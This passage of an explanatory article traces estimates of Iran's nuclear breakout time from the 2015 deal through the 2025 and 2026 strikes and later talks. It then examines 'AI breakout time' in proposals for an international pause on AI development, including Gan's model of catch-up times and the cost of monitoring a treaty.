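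The limits on uranium would have slowed the decline in breakout time until year 15. Without them, the same 14,567 SWU of yearly capacity could produce one bomb's worth in four to seven weeks from a large stock of 3.67% uranium, or in about nine days from 20% uranium, plus set-up time (arithmetic). Iran had said it intended to make 20% uranium again once the deal allowed it. Albright expected the breakout time to fall to a few days within a few years of that point. In the Belfer Center's guide, some contributors expected a breakout time of two to three months at year 15, and others expected a few weeks.

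Obama had acknowledged the problem in an April 2015 interview, reproduced in Iran Watch's *President Obama's NPR Interview on the Iran Nuclear Framework* (2015). He said that in years 13 to 15 Iran might have advanced centrifuges, and that breakout times "would have shrunk almost down to zero". The State Department said the next day that he had been describing a future without a deal. The Times of Israel's *Washington walks back 'near-zero' Iran breakout time comment* (2015) questioned this explanation, since Iran was already only two to three months from breakout and would not have needed another 13 years to get close to zero. The State Department's reading is also implausible because the transcript shows that Obama was answering a question about what would happen when the deal expired.

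Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu repeated the remark as proof that the deal only delayed the threat. Michigan Public's *Obama* (2015) reports that when NPR asked Obama again in August, he said breakout time would shrink "back down to roughly where it is now", meaning months. Either answer could have been right, depending on how soon Iran installed its best centrifuges and built up a stock of uranium enriched to 20% after the limits ended.

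Obama argued that the deal gained time while giving up little. If Iran was already a few months from breakout, he asked, why was it a bad deal to extend that to a year for 15 years and then return to where things stood? Fifteen years was an overstatement, because the breakout time would start to fall after year ten. Obama also argued that Iran's government or its interests might have changed by the end of the deal. If they hadn't, inspectors would have learned much more about the program, and a future president would have the same options he had.

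Albright, who took no position on whether Congress should approve the deal, doubted that last claim. By the time the limits ended, the sanctions that had led Iran to negotiate would have been gone for years, and other countries would have trade with Iran to protect. He noted that ten years after the 1994 agreement with North Korea, the United States had lost the leverage it had during those negotiations.

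## Estimates for Iran from 2018 to 2026 and how they were used

The 2015 deal broke down long before its limits were due to expire. President Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving it, and restored American sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them step by step. Its breakout time fell from about a year in January 2019 to less than a week in May 2025.

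The table lists the main estimates from those years, all of the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The Arms Control Association reported the estimates for 2019 and 2020. The Congressional Research Service gives those for March 2022 and May 2025, and an earlier edition of its report, on a Federation of American Scientists website, gives General Milley's estimate. Good Morning America covered Colin Kahl's testimony to a House committee. Antony Blinken's remark comes from WebJosh's *Blinken says Iran’s nuclear weapon breakout time is probably down to 1-2*, a repost of a news story.

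| Date | Who gave the estimate | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Dan Coats, Director of National Intelligence | About 12 months |
| June 2020 | Range reported by the Arms Control Association | 3–6 months |
| March 2022 | A State Department official | As little as one week |
| 2023 | Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's top policy official | About 12 days |
| March 2023 | General Mark Milley | 10–15 days |
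| July 2024 | Antony Blinken, Secretary of State | One or two weeks |
| May 2025 | Defense Intelligence Agency | Probably less than one week |

### What shortened the time

The first big drop in estimated breakout time came mainly from the growth of Iran's stockpile. By June 2020 Iran had 1,088 kg of uranium enriched to between 2 and 4.5%, according to the Arms Control Association, more than five times the 203 kg the deal allowed. Iran could now start entirely from enriched uranium, which cuts the work for one bomb to about 1,920 SWU. It was running just over 6,100 IR-1 centrifuges, and at 0.9 SWU a year each, they could do that work in a calculated time of about four months. The estimates ranged from three to six months because the stock's enrichment was mixed and Iran also had several hundred advanced centrifuges whose output was uncertain.

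Breakout time fell again as Iran enriched its uranium further. In April 2021, according to CSIS's *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*, Iran began making 60% enriched uranium with a cascade of IR-6 centrifuges at its pilot plant at Natanz. Once Iran had about 50 kg of this material, even a small plant could do the remaining enrichment in days.

Several of the official estimates for the whole breakout are shorter than the two weeks Albright and Burkhard had allowed for set-up alone. The officials didn't publish their assumptions, but Iran had found a way to shorten set-up. The Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes* notes that the IR-6 centrifuges at Fordow were connected so that operators could switch between enrichment levels more quickly.

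By August 2024, Iran could also break out in days at Fordow alone, deep inside a mountain. The Institute for Science and International Security argued in *We need a new discussion about Iran's nuclear weapons work* (2024) that Iran would once have had to keep inspectors out of several plants to break out quickly. It said much of the shift to a single site had happened in the previous few weeks.

Iran's engineers also learned to run advanced centrifuges, and they would keep that knowledge even if Iran diluted its uranium and dismantled centrifuges under a new agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service, State Department officials therefore expected a return to the 2015 limits to lengthen the breakout time, but to less than a year. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence official, said in 2021 that without this experience Iran would probably have used less efficient machines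 in a breakout.

### Why the estimate stopped falling

More than two years before Blinken gave an estimate of one or two weeks, the State Department had put Iran's breakout time at "as little as one week." The story about Blinken's remark was therefore wrong to call his estimate the shortest that US officials had ever given. The official estimates barely changed between March 2022 and May 2025, even though Iran's program was growing fast.

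Breakout time counts only the first bomb, so once a country has enough 60% uranium for one weapon, adding more doesn't shorten it. In early 2023 American officials said Iran's stock could supply several weapons if enriched further. By November 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence put the number at "more than a dozen". In the last full quarter before the June 2025 strikes, Fordow produced 166 kg of 60% uranium and the pilot plant at Natanz another 19 kg. This was enough for nearly four bombs (arithmetic), but it hardly affected the breakout time.

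A government watching only the breakout time would have missed most of this growth. By then, an estimate of how many bombs' worth of weapons-grade uranium Iran could produce in a month would have been more informative. General Kurilla's June 2025 estimate for ten weapons was close to this measure.

### The strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman. It destroyed the pilot enrichment plant at Natanz and the electrical building that supplied the whole site. Israel also struck Esfahan, including an unused line for making uranium metal, and killed at least 14 nuclear scientists during the twelve-day war. On June 21 the United States dropped 12 of its largest bunker-busting bombs on Fordow. It also hit Natanz and fired cruise missiles at Esfahan, apparently to close the tunnels where Iran kept enriched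 uranium.

Trump said the strikes had "completely and fully obliterated" the program. Within days, Fortune (2025) and other outlets reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had found a setback of only a few months. Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*, collected the competing claims, which were often about different things:

| Who | Claim | What it described |
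|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency | "Maybe a few months" | Delay to the program |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | A "matter of months" | Time until Iran could enrich again |
| Tulsi Gabbard, Director of National Intelligence | "Years" | Time to rebuild Natanz, Fordow and Esfahan |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | "Many years" | Delay to Iran's ability to build nuclear weapons |
| Pentagon | One to two years | Delay to the program |

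Gabbard and Grossi could both have been right, because Iran might have needed years to rebuild three large sites but only months to start a few cascades somewhere else. A few cascades are enough for a bomb if the 60% uranium survived. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the Pentagon, by contrast, seemed to disagree about the same thing, though neither explained whether the delay applied to enrichment, to a weapon or to the program as a whole. The agency's finding was an early, low-confidence judgment, according to CSIS, so a later revision was unsurprising.

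Albright took a middle position. He thought the American attack had effectively destroyed Iran's enrichment program for the time being, but he warned that Iran "retains an ability to break out" (InDaily Queensland, 2025). Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium was unaccounted for, as were advanced centrifuges intended for a new plant.

### Nine months to a year

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, beginning a longer war. In May, *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald, gave the first detailed account of how American intelligence agencies assessed the effect of both campaigns. It relied on three anonymous sources. Before June 2025, the agencies had thought Iran could produce the uranium for a bomb and build it in about three to six months. After that summer's strikes, they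 lengthened the estimate to between nine months and a year, and two months of fighting in 2026 had not changed it.

This figure is a time to a weapon, so it can't be compared with the days or weeks in the estimates up to May 2025. Someone who made that comparison would think the strikes had moved Iran from less than a week to most of a year. The proper comparison is with the earlier three to six months:

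| American estimate | Before June 2025 | After June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout time | Probably less than a week | No public estimate |
| Time to a weapon | 3–6 months | 9–12 months |

Using the middle of each range, the strikes therefore added about six months. That is fairly close to the Defense Intelligence Agency's early finding and well below the Pentagon's estimate of one to two years. Because enrichment and weaponization can overlap, we can't work out a breakout time from the new figure either. The added months could come from the loss of centrifuges, the destruction of the metal plant, the deaths of scientists or all of these.

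News outlets misreported the estimate almost immediately. Israel Hayom's *US intelligence assess Iran's nuclear timeline unchanged despite strikes on key sites* (2026) gave the earlier estimate of three to six months as the time Iran had needed for fissile material alone, at least thirteen times the Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate. Middle East Eye's *US intel says war on Iran has not set back Iran's nuclear* wrote that the strikes had moved the timeline "from about nine months to a year", as if they had added only three months. It also described the Pentagon's estimate of up to two years as double the one Reuters reported, but the Pentagon was estimating the time the strikes had added, while Reuters gave the total.

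Reuters' sources attributed the unchanged estimate partly to the choice of targets. Israel hit several nuclear sites in 2026, but American forces concentrated on conventional weapons, Iran's leaders and its military industry. There were also few nuclear targets left that bombs could safely destroy. Brewer pointed out that Iran still had all its nuclear material, as far as anyone knew, probably in places too deep for American bombs to reach.

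The estimate could be too short. Albright said the killing of leading scientists had made it much less certain that Iran could build a bomb that worked as intended. He told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed" but that practical know-how can be destroyed. The estimate could instead be too long if Iran has a secret plant. In its October 2026 update, the Congressional Research Service called the current estimate for weaponization unclear.

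### Unknown stock, machines and access

There was still no public American estimate of the breakout time itself by the end of 2026, and a useful one would have been hard to produce because each input to the calculation had become a guess.

The IAEA estimates that before the June 2025 strikes Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% and 184.1 kg enriched up to 20%. The Congressional Research Service gives these as weights of gas, but the IAEA's statement that the 60% stock could supply about ten bombs fits only if they are weights of uranium, because 440.9 kg of gas would contain enough for about seven. According to Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026), Grossi said in March 2026 that a little over 200 kg of the 60% material was probably underground at Esfahan. The rest could be at Natanz, Fordow or somewhere else. Iran kept the 60% material in canisters about the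 size of a scuba tank, and in June 2025 it told the IAEA that it was taking "special measures" to protect its material.

The IAEA lost track of Iran's centrifuge production in February 2021. After that, Iran could make more centrifuges than inspectors saw it install. Grossi thought it "extremely unlikely" that centrifuges had survived at the three bombed sites, but his assessment did not cover centrifuges in storage. Iran had also declared a third enrichment plant, at Esfahan. Inspectors were due to see it for the first time on June 13, 2025, the day Israel attacked.

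The International Atomic Energy Agency withdrew its inspectors in July 2025, after Iran passed a law against cooperating with it. Iran later let inspectors into the Bushehr power reactor but not the damaged sites.

The table shows how much the first two unknowns matter. It gives only the calculated time to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. The calculations assume cascades of 170 IR-6s, with each machine delivering the 6.6 SWU a year that Iran Watch inferred. The tails are the same as those used earlier for each starting level, with 0.3% for the 3.67% uranium.

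| Uranium available | One cascade | Three cascades | Nine cascades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 days | 7 days | 2 days |
| 20% | 3.6 months | 1.2 months | 12 days |
| 3.67% | 20 months | 7 months | 2.3 months |

These cases range from two days to 20 months, and all are possible given what outsiders know. Installing the centrifuges would add to these times. Soon after the 2025 strikes, CSIS worked through two cases in detail. In one, Iran could reach its 60% uranium and had thousands of centrifuges in storage. It would then need about six weeks to install nine cascades of IR-6s and five to ten days to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. CSIS put the total at one to three months, most of it spent on installation.

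In the other case, Iran has lost its 20% and 60% uranium and has to start with low-enriched uranium. CSIS estimated that the process would take at least six to twelve months. It also estimated six months to a year to restore production capacity, ten to twelve weeks to install 15 to 20 cascades, and one to two months to enrich the uranium. If these stages don't overlap, they add up to about nine to seventeen months, which is longer than the overall estimate.

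The Arms Control Association gave a worse case than either. If Iran had already installed advanced centrifuges at a small secret site and moved 60% uranium there, its breakout time could be "only weeks". Nobody has published evidence that such a site exists, but inspections are supposed to determine whether one does.

Losing access also makes a breakout time harder to interpret, because it is counted from the moment the country starts. While inspectors were visiting Natanz and Fordow regularly, other governments could be fairly sure that Iran hadn't started, so the full breakout time still lay ahead. After almost 18 months without inspections, even an estimate of nine months would not show that Iran was nine months away, because it might have started a year earlier.

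Intelligence agencies partly make up for this. An American official told the *New York Times* in March 2026 that the United States would very probably detect any attempt to move the uranium at Esfahan, although Iran could reach it through a small opening. American and Iranian officials have said that Iran didn't resume enrichment. These statements are reasons to doubt the worst case, but other governments can't check them as they could an inspector's count.

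### The talks at the end of 2026

A truce stopped most of the fighting in April 2026, and in June the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum of understanding. American officials said the draft required Iran, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium in return for a waiver of sanctions, according to WPLG's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). Iran reaffirmed in the memorandum that it would not obtain or develop nuclear weapons. Grossi expected inspectors to return under the agreement, as reported in Pandey's *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (2026). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, later said that fighting had resumed 15 days after the June ceasefire.

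The inspectors had not returned by November 18, when Grossi told the IAEA's board that the agency could not say where the uranium was or what had happened to it, according to ABC Color's *El OIEA pide a Irán cooperación para poder verificar si su programa* (2026). Grossi wanted to restore access gradually and keep it separate from the political talks, but Iran now insisted on a wider political agreement before any inspections, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* reported. Iran's stated reason was that Trump kept threatening to attack its nuclear sites, according to Mehr News Agency's *غروسي يتخذ موقفًا ضد إيران من جديد*. The threats may have helped prolong the uncertainty that made Iran's program seem dangerous.

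Earlier that month, *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (Weiss, 2026) relayed a report by the Saudi channel Al Arabiya of a compromise proposed by Pakistan and Qatar. Iran could enrich uranium to 3.67% at home, but would dilute its 60% enriched uranium and readmit inspectors. It would receive $6–9 billion of its frozen funds, and the United States would end its naval blockade. Al Arabiya cited unnamed sources, and neither Iran nor the United States is known to have accepted these terms.

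Dilution alone would not restore the one-year breakout time. If Iran mixed all 440.9 kg of its 60% enriched uranium with natural uranium until it reached 3.67%, it would have nearly nine tonnes, enough for about twelve bombs after further enrichment (own calculation). With that much feed, the 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges permitted in 2015 could produce enough material for one bomb in three to five months, not counting set-up time. An agreement would also have to cap the diluted stock or send most of it abroad. If inspectors could find only the 200 kg or so at Esfahan, the rest would be enough for almost five bombs.

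Exporting the uranium was one of the main points in dispute. Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared* reports that the talks had stalled by late November. Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its stock and never enrich again. Araghchi was willing to negotiate over the 60% uranium but not to send it abroad. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports the same position from the head of Iran's security council.

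Around the same time, Trump said any new attack would certainly target Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz. He added that the United States had seen no real activity there, according to Sky News Arabia's *عراقجي*. On December 1, as the blockade continued, he said he was no longer looking for an agreement "in any way, shape, or form", according to Business Standard's *US no longer seeking agreement with Iran, wants end to war*.

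### Capability and intent

Critics have long complained that breakout time measures what a country could do, but people treat it as a forecast of what the country will do. Iran's conduct between 2019 and 2025 strongly supports the complaint. For more than three years before the June 2025 strikes, American officials thought Iran was within about two weeks of having enough material for a bomb. In March 2025, US intelligence still judged that Iran was not building one. The IAEA, which had regular access to the enrichment plants, reported no diversion of uranium from them.

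One likely explanation is that Iran wanted a short breakout time as leverage. The Arms Control Association argued in 2020 that Iran's early breaches of the deal were carefully calibrated to put pressure on the other parties. Iran told the IAEA about each breach in advance and said it would reverse the breaches if it got sanctions relief. If this is right, Iran was using its breakout time in the negotiations much as American officials were.

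Deterrence could also explain Iran's restraint. Iran may have wanted a bomb but expected inspectors to notice and Israel or the United States to attack. Its restraint therefore doesn't prove that it had no interest in a weapon. The evidence about intent also became less clear. US intelligence said in early 2024 that Iran was not carrying out the key work needed for a testable device, but later assessments that year and in 2025 omitted that statement.

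In the war of June 2025, eight days passed between Israel's first strikes and the American attack on Fordow, which Israel lacked the weapons to destroy. That was longer than the Defense Intelligence Agency's breakout estimate, and inspectors no longer had access, but Iran is not known to have produced any weapons-grade uranium in that time. This is only modest evidence that Iran had no plan ready to break out as soon as it came under attack, because running a plant during a war is difficult and Iran may have been busy moving its uranium.

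### Diplomacy or attack

A short breakout time can be an argument for diplomacy. In 2023, Kahl told Congress that leaving the deal had cut the time Iran needed to produce one bomb's worth of material from twelve months to twelve days. He was defending the view that returning to the deal was better than having none. The comparison was fair and showed clearly what the deal had achieved.

The same number can also be used to argue for force, because it seems to set a deadline, as the Arms Control Association had warned. Both uses were possible at once in the spring of 2025. Iran's breakout time was about a week while Trump's envoy held five rounds of talks with Araghchi, and still about a week when Israel attacked before the sixth round.

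Officials who justified the strikes relied less on breakout time than this warning suggests. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said of an Iranian weapon when he announced the first attack, "It could be a year. It could be within months." His range was for time to a weapon and was compatible with American estimates. Neither he nor the American government presented evidence that Iran had decided to build one. Trump's claim that Iran was "weeks away" came closer to the mistake the critics feared.

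The 2026 war fits the warning even less well. By then, American intelligence thought Iran needed nine months to a year for a weapon. Iran's known enrichment plants were in ruins, and Trump had boasted that its program was "obliterated". He still described it as an imminent threat, and the Arms Control Association says he gave no evidence for this. The administration gave other reasons for the war, including protecting Iranian protesters and destroying missiles. Vice President JD Vance wrote that Iran "can never be allowed to obtain a nuclear weapon". A government with that aim could justify an attack whether the estimate was a week or a year.

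A short breakout time was neither sufficient nor necessary for an attack. Iran's breakout time had been very short for over three years before Israel struck, and the United States went to war again after its own estimate of the time to a weapon had roughly doubled. The metric probably made attacks easier to defend in public by getting people used to hearing that Iran was days or weeks from some step towards a bomb. But the timing of the two wars must have had other causes.

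Defenders of the metric can accept most of this. The State Department valued breakout time as a tool for negotiating limits on enrichment, not as a guide to what Iran's leaders wanted. A treaty can limit centrifuges and uranium, which inspectors can check, but not intent. Even the Arms Control Association considers limits that lengthen breakout time important, provided governments also address why a country might want a bomb.

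A capability estimate is also useful when a judgment about intent stops being true. The American assessment of March 2025 depended on one man, Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, who had not reauthorized the weapons program he suspended in 2003. By April 2026 he was dead and his son Mojtaba had succeeded him. A new leader could reverse that decision in a day, but he couldn't produce several hundred kilograms of 60% enriched uranium that quickly if Iran didn't already have it. This is the best reason to limit a country's capability even when nobody thinks it is building a bomb.

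## Breakout time in proposals to pause AI development

An agreement to pause AI development would permit AI systems up to some level of capability and forbid more capable ones. Its members would need to know how long a country that broke it would take to get from the permitted level to a dangerous one. Some authors call this breakout time, after the nuclear measure. "AI breakout time" is a clearer name, because the nuclear term refers to producing weapons-grade material. It measures how long the rise in capability would take, not how long it would take to turn an AI tool into an agent.

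### A broader definition

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines breakout time as the time a country would need to "develop dangerous AI capabilities or do certain AI activities", probably in violation of an agreement. The institute is a Berkeley nonprofit that considers human extinction a likely result of the current path of AI development. The agenda calls on governments to build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI work worldwide.

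"Certain AI activities" is a broad phrase. Barnett and Scher ask how long China or North Korea would need to produce a chip comparable to Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, and how long a state would need to build a secret data center. A country that already has the chips and the data center could start training at once. An AI breakout time therefore depends on what the country has at the start, as the nuclear estimate does, but also on which forbidden activity marks the end.

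The agenda lists about 400 research questions, including how long AI breakout time would need to be, but it gives no estimates of that time. Barnett and Scher say that if countries deterred each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects, stability would require governments to detect and respond to dangerous development faster than any one country could break out. Essentially the same condition applied to Iran.

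Barnett and Scher suggest lengthening the AI breakout time by dismantling data centers, chips and chip factories. This may not be enough if AI systems can already automate AI research, because the breakout time could then be very short even with little compute. Countries might have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones. Barnett and Scher think this would be difficult to verify.

Better algorithms cause a similar problem by reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability. A limit on chips that guaranteed a year of breakout time at first might later guarantee only a few months. Uranium enrichment is more predictable because the minimum work it requires doesn't change when techniques improve.

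### Choosing the permitted level by the time left

In September 2026, shortly before a summit between President Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping, an online proposal used AI breakout time to decide the level at which AI development should be paused. The permitted level would be low enough that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least a specified time to develop AI that can improve itself without human help, or AI that enables people to carry out biological attacks. The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal similarly worked backward from a target time. Governments could instead freeze AI at its current level, ban a particular capability or cap the number of chips.

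Under the proposal, the estimated AI breakout time would have to be at least two to three years, so that the true figure is at least one. Governments that thought they had three years but had only one could probably still respond, whereas they might not be able to if they thought they had one year but had only four months. The one-year minimum is arbitrary, but the margin is sensible, because estimates for the Iran deal ranged from about seven to twelve months even though inspectors could count the centrifuges.

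A wide margin also makes sense because each new model can help researchers build the next one faster. Going from 80% to 100% of the way to dangerous capabilities should therefore take less time than going from 60% to 80%. The proposal contrasts this with uranium, where each pound supposedly takes the same work to enrich.

That contrast is only partly right, since the last stage of enrichment is also the quickest. But a more capable AI model can speed up the research that remains, while highly enriched uranium doesn't make centrifuges spin any faster. Analysts can also calculate the remaining enrichment work from a formula, and no equivalent formula exists for AI.

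In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the Texas A&M economist Gan (2026) models how strong this effect could be. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which lasts 18 months at full speed. Gan assumes that compute keeps growing and that, for the same compute, research goes ten times as fast at the end as at the start. The table gives the time left from different points in this period, calculated from Gan's equations.

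| Share of the capability gain already made | Time left at full speed |
|---|---|
| None | 18 months |
| 20% | 8 months |
| 50% | 3 months |
| 80% | 3 weeks |

A pause would have to begin only about a tenth of the way through this period to leave a full year. The whole period is less than two years from the end, so meeting the September proposal's two-year target would require pausing before the period starts or taking away compute.

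These times depend on an assumption about how much AI speeds up AI research, and evidence for that assumption is limited. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026) found empirical support for rapid progress toward fully automated AI research, but says it is less clear how much automation would accelerate capabilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says this possible acceleration complicates every forecast. If the effect is weak, countries could allow more capable AI and still have a year to respond.

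The September proposal estimated that fully self-improving AI was one to two years away. It suggested destroying the weights of OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, because freezing them would leave too little time. Destroying them would set everyone back only to the best model with publicly downloadable weights, which the proposal estimated was six to eight months behind the leaders. Adding that gap to the one-to-two-year estimate gives about 18 to 32 months, and researchers would probably cover the lost ground faster the second time. Deleting the models would therefore not reliably achieve the two-to-three-year target without limits on chips as well.

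Negotiators could trade the limit on chips against the limit on model capability, as they did with centrifuges and uranium. If the permitted models were less capable, the AI breakout time might stay the same with twice as many chips. The proposal would also let the overseeing authority lower the permitted level if someone published a more efficient training method. This would protect the breakout time but be much harder to negotiate than a fixed limit, since companies and governments would have to accept that they might be ordered to destroy a working system because of somebody else's discovery.

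### How long a rival needs to catch up

Gan's main calculation estimates how long a following country would need to catch up with the leading country if the leader stopped. This is a narrower measure than the time to a dangerous capability.

The follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader's work. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. If the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, the catch-up time is:

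T* = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

u = δG ÷ a

G is the capability gap between the leader and the follower when the leader stops, δ (delta) is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and a is the follower's monthly progress from its own research. The ratio of progress from diffusion to progress from the follower's own research at the start of the pause is u.

Suppose the gap is 100 points, diffusion closes 13.2% of it a month, and the follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month. Then u is 13.2 ÷ 3.4, or about 3.9, and the catch-up time is ln(4.9) ÷ 0.132, or about 12 months.

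A leader with a six-month lead can stop for about a year before the follower overtakes it. The follower initially gains 16.6 points a month, which would close the gap in six months if it continued, but its gains from diffusion shrink. After six months it is still 31 points behind and diffusion adds only about four points a month, so catching up takes another six months.

Gan took the six-month lead and the twelve-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, and calculated how much diffusion they imply. In this simple version, diffusion accounts for about 80% of the follower's initial progress, though nobody has measured the real share. With the same catch-up time, a four-month lead would imply 94% and an eight-month lead 58%.

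### Why the time shrinks during a pause

If both countries pause, the gap between their AI systems stays the same, but in Gan's example their compute keeps doubling every six months. Gan assumes that four times the compute makes research twice as fast, so a country's potential research speed doubles every year. A follower that waits a year before cheating can therefore do research twice as fast as it could have when the pause began.

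The formula shows roughly what this does. Doubling the follower's own progress to 6.8 points a month cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to 8.2, and doubling it again cuts the time to 5.1 (arithmetic). Gan's full model, in which research also accelerates while the follower is catching up, gives slightly longer times:

| Months since the pause began | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months |
| 6 | 10.25 months |
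| 12 | 8.61 months |
| 18 | 7.10 months |
| 24 | 5.74 months |

Someone comparing the two countries' AI systems would see no change over these two years, but the time available to respond would fall by more than half. A rule requiring inspectors to find a violation within ten months would be adequate at the start. If the follower began cheating after a year, inspectors could meet that deadline and still discover the violation about six weeks after the follower had caught up.

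### When monitoring costs too much

A shrinking catch-up time doesn't end the agreement immediately, because countries can pay for more monitoring. Gan uses a simple game-theory model to estimate when they would no longer be willing to pay.

In the example, each country values a mutual pause at 2.5 units, an open race at 1 and a successful secret breakout at 3.2. If the other country discovers the breakout in time, it restarts its own program and both end up in the race. A potential cheater therefore compares a certain 2.5 with a gamble between 3.2 and 1. If p is the chance of being caught in time, the two are equal when:

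3.2 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 2.5

This gives p = 0.32, so a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating.

In Gan's model, monitoring detects a secret program at a random time, and countries can raise the average detection rate by spending more. A pause is worth 1.5 units more to each country than a race, which at the assumed cost of monitoring covers at most 0.0556 detections per month. At that rate, the chance of detection reaches 32% after 6.89 months, a period Gan calls the critical window. If the follower can catch up in less time, enough monitoring to deter it would cost more than the 1.5 units gained by pausing. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9, the last point at which both countries would still choose the agreement.

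Deterrence in this sense gives weak protection. With a 32% chance of timely detection, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Even if both countries spent the most they were willing to on monitoring, a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed about half the time (arithmetic). This may be acceptable to a government that only compares average payoffs, as Gan assumes, but it would not reassure one that thought a single successful breakout could be catastrophic.

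Changing one assumption at a time moves the final date a good deal:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

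The pause in the example lasts 36 months. With cheaper monitoring, the limit of 31.8 months is the point after which the pause would end before a cheater could catch up. Safety research helps because it makes cooperation less risky and therefore more valuable to both countries.

### When the rivals are nearly equal

The original follower relies mostly on diffusion, which slows down as it catches up. A rival with more research capacity of its own doesn't slow down in this way, and it benefits more from growing compute. Gan keeps the follower six months behind and varies how it makes progress:

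| Follower | Catch-up time at the start | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|---|
| Gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion | 12 months | 18.9 |
| Gets 41% from diffusion | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| Keeps pace through its own research alone | 6 months | Never holds |
| Has as much compute as the leader and no diffusion | 4.4 months | Never holds |

Deterring the last of these followers takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the first. Halving the cost of monitoring would reduce the critical window to 3.45 months, so an agreement could begin, but it would last only about five months (calculated from Gan's equations).

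If the countries are equally capable, a cheater takes the lead immediately, so catch-up time doesn't apply. Whether a pause can hold then depends on how large a lead the cheater needs before the other country can't recover. In the example, no agreement is possible if a lead equal to six months of full-speed progress is decisive. If a decisive lead is nine months, the pause holds until month 5.7, and if it is twelve months, until month 12.4. Nobody knows how large a decisive lead would be, so this model can't show whether near-equal rivals could sustain a pause.

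A small lead can also make an agreement harder by changing what each side expects from a race. The original example assumes each country would get half the control over the outcome. If the leader would get 55%, the follower has less reason to cooperate and more to gain by cheating, and the final date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

### How much to trust the dates

Gan calls these numbers illustrative, and the dates are not estimates of how long a real treaty would last. The assumed duration of full-speed progress hardly matters, because doubling it from 18 months to 36 moves the final date only to month 19.1. The values that countries place on cooperating, racing and cheating matter much more, and Gan says no evidence guides the choice of those values.

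In the AI Futures Project scenario, there is a 75% chance of catastrophe if one country develops AI at full speed. When Gan uses the scenario's risks in the game, a race looks so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart after catching the follower cheating. The leader's threat to restart is therefore not believable, so monitoring can't deter cheating. The threat becomes believable after 6.1 months of safety research, and the pause then holds only until month 10.4. If the scenario's chance of catastrophe is 25% instead, a pause is worth less to both countries and holds for about three days.

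The model also treats being overtaken, even temporarily, as a decisive loss. In Gan's calculations, if the follower cheats from the start and the leader stays paused for the full 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader. But the leader then restarts and still reaches the final milestone first. If only finishing first matters, the follower's breakout fails even though nobody responds to it.

Another assumption is that safety research doesn't improve capabilities, so countries can continue it without narrowing the gap. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay written when GPT-4 was the leading model, argues that the two kinds of research are almost inseparable. If so, the safety research that Gan recommends could shorten the catch-up time as well as make the pause more valuable. Countries could also use safety research as cover for forbidden work.

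So month 18.9 shouldn't guide the length of any treaty. The finding that the time to respond shrinks is much better supported, because it depends only on capabilities staying frozen and a cheater's research benefiting from growing compute.

### Limiting compute as well as capability

The Iran deal avoided this problem for its first ten years by limiting both the centrifuges in operation and the stock of enriched uranium. Gan's pause resembles a deal that limits the stock but lets centrifuge capacity double every six months. Under the deal's actual limits, Iran's breakout time was about ten and a half months by the ideal calculation. If capacity had doubled every six months, a breakout begun after one year would have taken 2.6 months, and one begun after two years would have taken about 20 days. These figures come from simple arithmetic that holds capacity constant once the breakout starts.

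In Gan's model, AI catch-up time falls more slowly, because extra compute has diminishing returns and the follower gets much of its progress from diffusion. It wouldn't fall at all if compute stopped growing. A limit on compute would therefore directly address the cause of the decline, although better algorithms could still shorten the catch-up time.

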